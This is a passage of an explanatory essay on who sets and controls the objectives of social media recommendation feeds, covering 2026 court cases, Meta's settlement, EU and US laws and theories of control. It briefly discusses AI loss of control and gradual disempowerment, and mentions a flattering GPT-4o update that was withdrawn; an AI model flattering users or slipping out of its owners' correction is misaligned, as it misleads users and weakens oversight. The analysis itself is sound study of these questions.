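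### What the Los Angeles jury judged

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that the two companies had negligently designed and operated their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately, as Rossini reported in *Design on Trial* (2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known by her initials, K.G.M., had used YouTube and Instagram from an early age. Zuckerberg gave his testimony about Meta's goals for time spent at this trial.

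According to The Tech Portal, the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. Punitive damages brought the total to $6 million and Meta's share to $4.2 million. Meta earns that much in about eleven minutes, so the verdict matters mainly because thousands of similar cases are pending.

K.G.M.'s lawyers had to get around Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so they blamed the design of the apps instead of any particular video. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists three parts of that design: feeds that never end, videos that start by themselves, and recommendation systems that keep selecting material to hold the user's attention. Blaming the recommendation systems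 for this is very close to complaining about what they optimize.

But the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, told the jurors that they couldn't hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. Her instruction, as quoted by the think tank AEI, allowed liability only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of a platform's "design or operation". Some press reports say the jury blamed personalized recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with that instruction. The jurors heard a good deal about engagement, which may have influenced them, but they didn't rule that ranking by engagement is negligent.

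In November 2025, Kuhl separated features tied to publishing content, which Section 230 might protect, from features such as the timing of notifications, the Cobb County Courier reports. A future court could reasonably put an objective in either group. A decision to maximize minutes looks like design, since engineers make it before they know which videos anyone will upload. But it affects users only through the videos the system then recommends, which also ties it to publishing.

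In June, Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling. An appeals court that read Section 230 more broadly could undo the verdict without deciding whether the apps are safe.

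A New Mexico case dealt more directly with the ranking system. The state alleged that Instagram's algorithms had recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children, according to Tech Policy Press. A jury found that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled the exploitation of minors, and the company faced $375 million in penalties. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change how young people can use its platforms, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

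### What Meta agreed to change

Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later the company settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, and a separate deal with Texas brought the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The judge signed the main agreement the same day (PPC Land (2026) cites the order), so its terms bind the company, although many reports called it a proposal.

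About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. Over ten years that comes to $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The changes to the apps probably matter more, and the main ones apply to users under 18.

| Term | Effect on the personalized feed |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, not counting direct messages, unless a verified parent changes the limit | None until the time runs out |
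| No access to most of either app from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | None at other times |
| No push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, unless a parent allows them | None |
| Like and reaction counts hidden by default | None directly |
| An option to use a chronological feed that isn't personalized | Replaces it for those who switch |

Meta must also prompt teenagers to pause, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and get better at identifying users' ages. The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* adds that Meta must strengthen safeguards against bullying, eating disorders and self-harm, which could keep some posts out of teenagers' feeds. But none of the published terms sets a label, a weight or a launch metric, so Meta can still choose what to optimize when it ranks a teenager's personalized feed.

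The time limit still reduces how much extra use Meta can get from that ranking. Suppose three teenagers would use the apps for 30, 100 and 200 minutes a day, and a new ranking would raise each figure by 10%. Without a limit, Meta gains 3, 10 and 20 minutes, or 33 in all. With a limit of 120 minutes, it gains only 13, because the third teenager already reaches the limit. Meta no longer has a reason to make the heaviest user's feed harder to leave, at least within a single day, but its incentive with the other two is as strong as before.

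A limit that applies automatically should have more effect than the tools it replaces. An internal document cited at the Los Angeles trial showed that only 1.1% of teenage users had turned on Meta's existing daily limit. That figure suggests that few teenagers will turn on the chronological feed, which is also optional. Parents who use Meta's supervision tools can require the feed, so take-up may depend largely on them.

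*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar objections. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out that the agreement leaves infinite scroll in place. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, says it relies too much on parents and doesn't address the default algorithms. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding, though, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects the reports to stay confidential. The auditor checks compliance with the agreement, which provides no standard for judging what the algorithms optimize.

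Meta came closer to changing the ranking on its own initiative. According to Gizmodo, it was testing ways in June to stop teenagers seeing too many posts of certain kinds in one go. That is a re-ranking rule like the ones TikTok's engineers wrote in 2021, and Meta can drop it at any time.

The settlement does address one pressure on owners, the risk that users may leave for a rival with fewer restrictions. About $5.3 billion of the total is due only if competitors accept similar limits and also pay into the fund. Accounts differ on how much the rivals would pay. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that YouTube and TikTok would split a matching sum, while Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, reports that each would pay about $5.3 billion. If the rivals agree, Meta will tighten its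 own daily limit and lengthen the night-time block. Meta has an obvious interest in rivals accepting the limits, since it would otherwise be the only large platform with them, but it is also true that teenagers who reach the limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead.

The settlement doesn't cover the lawsuits by individuals and school districts. Meta settled with two more teenagers in October 2026, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant in the second Los Angeles trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. The same month, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a separate case about data privacy and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal. Settlements pay plaintiffs sooner, but fewer courts then rule on whether an objective counts as part of a product's design.

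### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why, and any options users have to change those parameters. The disclosures that Moehring and colleagues reviewed in 2025 left out how companies judge success.

The other relevant articles apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create, including risks to minors and to mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, and lists adapting the recommender system as one way to do it. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on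 profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

An owner can comply with Article 38 and keep its objective. When TikTok introduced its feed without profiling in 2023, it showed popular videos from the user's area and from around the world. Popularity also measures engagement, but it isn't tailored to each user. The right to another feed also doesn't help much if it is hard to use. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of a feed without profiling, because its apps kept switching them back.

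Articles 34 and 35 could apply to the objective itself, because a regulator can decide that a company's measures are inadequate. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breaks the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It thought TikTok would need to introduce effective breaks, phase out infinite scroll and adapt its recommender.

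TikTok rejected these findings, which are a step towards a decision that can carry a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Even if the Commission demanded that TikTok "adapt the recommender", the company would still pick the new weights. The Commission was more specific in its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which advise platforms to rely more on what children explicitly say they want, and less on their behaviour, when ranking content. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them when it judges whether platforms protect children properly.

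### American laws on "addictive feeds"

California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that forbid platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The laws define such a feed mainly by the data it uses, not by what it optimizes. Broadly, a feed is addictive if it selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. Platforms may still show minors posts from accounts they follow, newest first. A platform could apparently also show every teenager in the state the same hundred videos with the longest average viewing time, but it would need a parent's consent for a personalized feed that tried to maximize what teenagers learn.

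A law that limits a feed's use of personal data is practical because an inspector can check whether the feed uses such data more easily than whether it maximizes the right thing. The law also removes much of what makes the feed's predictions accurate, but it treats careful and careless owners alike.

Companies have challenged these laws as restrictions on free speech. In 2024 the US Supreme Court wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform that arranges posts according to its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does. The court left open whether this covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. If it doesn't, a company that ranks posts by its own judgement of quality would have a stronger free-speech claim than one that ranks them by predicted clicks.

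In September 2025, the federal appeals court that covers California decided that whether a personalized feed is speech depends on the facts of each platform. It refused to block the California rule for all members of the industry group NetChoice at once. Two months later, Meta (2025) filed its own complaint against California's attorney general. New York's ban takes effect 180 days after that state's attorney general finalizes the detailed rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

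The California ruling did block the part of the law that required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta agreed to almost the same thing in its 2026 settlement. Calvert reports a criticism that some of the settlement's terms would be unconstitutional if a legislature imposed them, and the term on like counts is a good example. A lawsuit can therefore sometimes change more than a statute can, if the company would rather settle than risk losing at trial.

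In a case about a girl named Nylah, a different appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the platform's own speech. Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's content, therefore didn't apply (Daily Journal). If the companies call the ranking their own expression, they strengthen their case against the state laws but may lose Section 230's protection against people who say the ranking harmed them.

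### Who sets the objective at TikTok in the United States?

A 2024 law went further than any of these rules by requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban. On 22 January 2026 TikTok announced that a new joint venture had taken over. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, each hold 15%. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. Most of the joint venture's directors are American.

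According to the announcement, the venture will retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm using American users' data, and Oracle will keep the algorithm in its cloud. The venture also decides what content to moderate. Other TikTok companies, still under ByteDance, continue to run advertising and online shopping in the United States.

On paper, the venture controls the ranking system, but the announcement didn't say who chooses the weights or the launch metric. Retraining the model on new data doesn't change its objective if it still predicts the same reactions and the weights stay the same. The law's backers worried mostly that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. A change of owner can reduce those risks without changing the feed's objective. The new investors also have the usual reasons to want people to come back, and ByteDance's advertising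 business still depends on how long people stay.

### Telling the feed what you want

Since late 2025, several companies have let users describe what they want to see. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", introduced in December 2025, lists the topics the system has inferred a person likes in Reels and lets them ask for more or less of each. On Threads, users can post a public request beginning "Dear Algo", which affects their feed for three days. YouTube has tested a custom feed based on a typed prompt.

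These tools do more than hide one post at a time, but people mostly use them to tell the system what interests them. For example, if someone asks for more gardening, the app might add 3 points to every gardening video.

| Video | Score from predicted watch time | Score after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| "Funniest garden disasters" | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| How to prune a rose | 3.5 | 6.5 |

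Both gardening videos now come before the prank, so the request has worked. But the disasters still come before the lesson, because the app orders gardening videos by how long it expects the person to watch. The companies haven't published how they combine such requests with their usual scores, so the real calculation may differ. None of them lets users set how much watch time counts, though, and the companies still choose their top-level metrics.

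A user could come closer to setting an objective by typing "videos I'll be glad I watched". But unless the company had survey answers to a similar question, the software would probably just choose videos on topics that sound wholesome.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment on X gave users more control than this, because participants could set the weights on human values that ordered their feeds. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, lets people install feeds that outside developers built with their own ranking rules. Its users can choose between objectives, including ones the company would not have picked, but they have to find those feeds and trust whoever wrote them.

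## Does setting the goal amount to controlling the system?

Courts and regulators have mostly left platform owners to decide what their feeds maximize. People who study that decision disagree about whether it gives owners control of their feeds.

One view is that owners are in control, because people choose the objective and can revise it when it goes wrong. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy come close to this view, and YouTube's managers describe their own work similarly. Narayanan thinks owners have power without control, since a new objective can change what millions of people see without having the effects the owner wanted. A third view is that owners are losing control, because competition and the platforms' own measurements determine which objectives last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar but more general argument about economies, cultures and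 states. YouTube's choice of watch time as its objective in 2012 is useful for comparing these views, because the company explained its reasons and later revised the choice.

### An objective as an unfinished contract

YouTube's managers now talk quite openly about flawed metrics. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90 of uploads in their feed YouTube director says*, a director named Beaupré says that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value" and describes a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes. In Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*, his colleague Alves says that YouTube has moved on from clicks and now maximizes long-term satisfaction. On this account, the company finds the faults in each metric and fixes them.

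*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) offers a theory that partly supports this account. It compares giving an AI system an objective with hiring someone under a contract. A complete contract would state the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. People can't think of everything, extra terms cost money, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't observe. Even a simple order for peas at a fixed price may not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

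Watch time was incomplete in this way. It dealt with the case YouTube's engineers had in mind, the viewer who clicks on a misleading thumbnail and leaves, but not with viewers who fall asleep or sit through twenty minutes to get three minutes of advice. The largest gap was whether people were glad they had watched, which economists would call non-contractible because YouTube's logs didn't record it.

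Sometimes people leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. The equivalent for an AI system is planning from the start to revise its objective. If YouTube had such a plan, its 2017 surveys were a renegotiation, and the faults of watch time don't show that the company had lost control. But in 2012 its leaders based a four-year target on watch time that was supposed to guide every major decision, and they probably would not have done that if they had expected to revise the metric soon.

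The comparison also shows why revision is harder than it sounds. When an employment contract doesn't cover a situation, law and custom fill the gap. A shop assistant whose boss wants customers to stay longer knows not to lock the doors. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that human contracts depend on this outside support, which AI systems lack. Engineers can retrain a ranking model whenever they like, so most resistance to a new metric comes from people, such as creators who earn their living under the old one and teams whose targets are based on it. People negotiating a contract sometimes keep quiet about a gap because closing it would cost them money. A creator who has found a loophole has the same reason to keep quiet, and so does a manager whose team meets its target because of one.

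### How far a platform can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure how much a platform can change what people do. Let z(u) be what person u does now, and z_f(u) what the same person would do if the platform took action f. For a group U and a set of possible actions F, the platform's performative power is

P = max over f in F of the average, across everyone in U, of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

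(The original definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.) The people can be viewers, with z(u) as the minutes they spend on one kind of video, or creators, with z(u) as the length or subject of their videos.

Suppose three people each watch 10 minutes of gaming videos a day. A new ranking raises the first person's viewing to 16 minutes, lowers the second's to 4 and leaves the third's unchanged. The total is still 30 minutes, but individual viewing has changed by an average of (6 + 6 + 0) ÷ 3 = 4 minutes, so P is at least 4. The measure counts every change, whether or not the owner wanted it. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator doesn't need to know the company's objective or whether the company achieves it.

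P is the largest effect among all the actions available, so the effect of any single action is a minimum for P. Views fell by about a fifth on the day YouTube switched to watch time. If the average viewer had been watching ten videos a day, and nothing else changed that day, YouTube's power over views was at least two videos per person. Hardt and colleagues make a similar estimate from a 2015 study of search advertising. In that study, showing an ad in the first position instead of the second added 0.48 clicks per 100 showings, a 21% increase over the roughly 2.3 clicks it got in the second position.

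"Performative Power" distinguishes learning what people already do from steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or sell. Training a model on past data aims only to learn. Choosing between versions by A/B test can also steer, because the test records how people behave under each version. YouTube's engineers could therefore have changed people's habits unintentionally by launching the versions that scored well. If a platform has little performative power, meaning little ability to change how people behave, it can gain little from steering.

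### Responding to the right reasons

An owner can have a great deal of performative power and still fail to get what it wants. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which is mainly about weapons that select their own targets, argues that a person who can press a button doesn't necessarily have meaningful control. Under the paper's "tracking" condition, the system must also respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons, or the facts behind them, changed.

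One example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

Suppose the reason to recommend a video is that the viewer will be glad to have seen it. One person would happily watch a certain video for twenty minutes, while another would spend the same twenty minutes waiting for a payoff that never comes. The reason applies only to the first person, but a model that ranks by watch time gives the video the same score for both. Longer watch time usually accompanies satisfaction, and it worked better than clicks because it reflected whether people left at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a reasonable level of reliability, so an imperfect metric could pass.

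Whether YouTube had control in this sense depends on which reasons count. The company also wanted more viewing for its own sake, and the system served that aim very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require the reasons to be the user's. They accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, and that people will disagree about which moral reasons are relevant. If growth was all that mattered to YouTube, it had a good deal of control. If satisfied viewers mattered too, as the company said in 2012, it had what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call "causal control" over the feed without the "rational control" that responsibility requires. YouTube's decision to start surveying viewers suggests that it cared about satisfaction and knew that watch time couldn't measure it.

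### Which objectives survive

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether an owner's choice of goal can last. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. If AI replaces that work, the systems depend less on people, who also have less money and influence to steer them with. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to companies that delegate more to AI, so even managers who see the danger come under pressure to delegate too.

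The paper mentions feeds only briefly. It says that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, but gives no data for this. It also notes that creators tailor their content to what the algorithms promote.

The argument applies to watch time in two ways. An owner who stops pursuing viewing hours may lose them to rivals. Inside the company, staff judge possible replacements partly by the current metric. Meta's researchers preferred the survey question that best predicted return visits, and Facebook's integrity staff wouldn't launch a fix that materially reduced MSI. Managers approve each of these decisions, but over the years the objectives that remain are those that scored well on the old metrics.

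YouTube's 2012 switch is a strong counterexample to the second part. YouTube measured its success by views, yet managers launched the new ranking even though it cut views by a fifth. An owner can act against its own metric, at least when it has another one that it trusts more.

In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two companies offering identical services have no performative power, because people can leave. Real platforms are far from identical, but the result suggests that competition limits how far an owner can steer users, as well as the owner's own freedom. This protects users from being pushed around, though it would also limit what a well-meaning owner could do.

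An owner can lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes this point about AI in general, and Facebook's trouble with political parties is a good example. The Polish party's staff said the algorithm had pushed them into negative campaigning. Facebook hadn't asked for this, and many users said their feeds had got worse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how those technologies developed. People also respond to what they believe a technology is doing to them, so fear of losing control could provoke a sharp reaction. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues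 do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion.

The history of feeds gives Jedlička some support. Haugen leaked documents, states sued, and juries found against Meta. But this opposition took years, and the settlement it produced limits teenagers' hours while leaving Meta to choose the objective. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit replies to people who expect one institution to rescue another. He grants that states can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but argues that a declining need for people would weaken all of them at once.

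An advertising-funded feed still needs human viewers to earn money, those viewers can leave, and people still run the courts. Feeds are therefore evidence that competition and measurement can narrow an owner's choices, but not that this loss of control is irreversible.

### Is repeated correction a kind of control?

Someone who thinks owners are in control could reply that no one steers perfectly. A driver constantly makes small corrections, and we don't say the car is out of control. If YouTube and Facebook kept fixing their metrics, perhaps that is all control of a complicated system can mean.

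The reply is good, but it depends on how quickly the corrections come and whether they bring the system closer to the intended outcome. A driver sees the edge of the road within a fraction of a second, whereas the platforms took much longer to notice that something needed correcting.

| Metric or weight | Adopted | Flaw recognized inside the company | Changed | Delay after recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
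| YouTube: views | By 2011 | By September 2011 | March 2012 | About six months |
| YouTube: watch time | March 2012 | By 2015, when staff noticed tabloid videos on homepages | January 2017, when surveys were added | One to two years |
| Facebook: extra weight on angry reactions | 2017 | Late 2017 as a worry, 2019 as a finding | September 2020, when the weight fell to zero | Nearly three years after the worry, about nine to twenty months after the finding |
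| Facebook: predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares | 2018 or early 2019 | By April 2019 | Spring 2020, for politics and health only | About a year |

Some of these dates are debatable. One employee's question doesn't mean the company knew of a flaw, and large companies receive many warnings that turn out to be wrong. Facebook also cut the weight on reactions in smaller steps before 2020, and YouTube began demoting tabloid videos in 2015 without waiting for a new metric. But the table leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed, such as the way X's published weights reward time that users later regret.

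Delay matters most when people adapt to the metric. Suppose each new metric works well for six months before creators learn to exploit it. If the company takes another six months to replace it, the company has a working metric half the time. If replacing it takes two years, the company has a working metric for only 6 months out of every 30, or a fifth of the time, even though it keeps correcting.

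There is less evidence on whether the corrections brought the platforms closer to what the companies wanted. Misleading thumbnails became less common on YouTube after 2012, and Facebook's users saw less misinformation after the company stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking. But YouTube hasn't published data on whether viewers have become more satisfied since 2017, so outsiders can't tell how well its largest correction worked.

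### What correction requires

YouTube's fastest correction began when engineers looked at whole visits, which gave them evidence about viewers that didn't depend on view counts. Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, was senior enough to propose a new goal to the company's leaders, who had a motive to accept it because they wanted YouTube to compete with television for people's time.

Facebook's data scientists had measured the harm from angry reactions by 2019, but they couldn't act on the evidence themselves, and managers rejected or weakened several proposals. Users were just as active after the problem was fixed, so lost activity doesn't explain the delay.

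Correcting a faulty metric therefore requires a measure of the outcome that doesn't share its faults, and someone with the authority and motive to act on that measure. YouTube could never have learned which minutes people regretted by collecting more data on minutes watched. OpenAI's A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness, but the company began withdrawing the update within days, so a company can act quickly once it accepts that something is wrong.

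Once a system optimizes a measure, that measure can't serve as an independent check on the system. YouTube's system now optimizes survey answers, but the company could keep some survey questions out of the ranking and use them only to judge the results. Companies also need an independent check on whether their fixes work. Nieman Lab quotes a Facebook employee who wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", about the company's attempts to rank harmful posts lower.

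The hardest part of controlling the system may be having a reason to change it. When Stepanov asked to extend the limits on reshares beyond politics and health, the likely drop in MSI stood in the way because MSI was still the goal. YouTube's switch in 2012 also hurt the company's own measure of success, but its leaders had found a goal they preferred.

Outsiders could supply some of the missing motive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete because they expect a court to fill the gaps later, when it has better information. The auditor in Meta's settlement will have such information but no standard for judging what the feed maximizes.

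### Responsibility without control

An owner may be responsible for an effect it couldn't control. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second condition, "tracing", it should always be possible to trace what a system does back to at least one person who designed or used it. They give the example of a drunk driver who can't control the car at the moment of the crash. The driver is still responsible, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive home. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead.

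Facebook's managers were in a position somewhat like the driver's. They chose to give an angry face five times the weight of a like, though they couldn't choose which posts would enrage people. The employee who questioned this before the launch also warned that it could let in "more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. It would have been much harder to foresee that European parties would say they had changed their policies to suit the feed. Facebook is less to blame for that effect in 2018 than after April 2019, when its own researchers reported it, because leaving an objective alone is a decision once the owner knows about the effect and can change the objective.

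Dividing the work doesn't remove this responsibility. Covington's team trained YouTube's model to predict watch time, but the engineers didn't choose the metric. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow a safe response, but can't inspect every part, so the blame for a hidden fault may fall on its designers. By the same reasoning, engineers should ask whether a metric can do what the company claims, while most of the responsibility rests with whoever chose it and could have changed it.

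Legal responsibility also doesn't require full control. Some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm, while criminal liability usually requires knowledge and intention. The Los Angeles jury could therefore find Meta and YouTube negligent without deciding that either company had meant to harm K.G.M. But Hardt and colleagues warn that inferring harm from power over people takes further argument. A regulator who showed that YouTube could change everyone's viewing by two videos a day would still have to show that the change had hurt someone.
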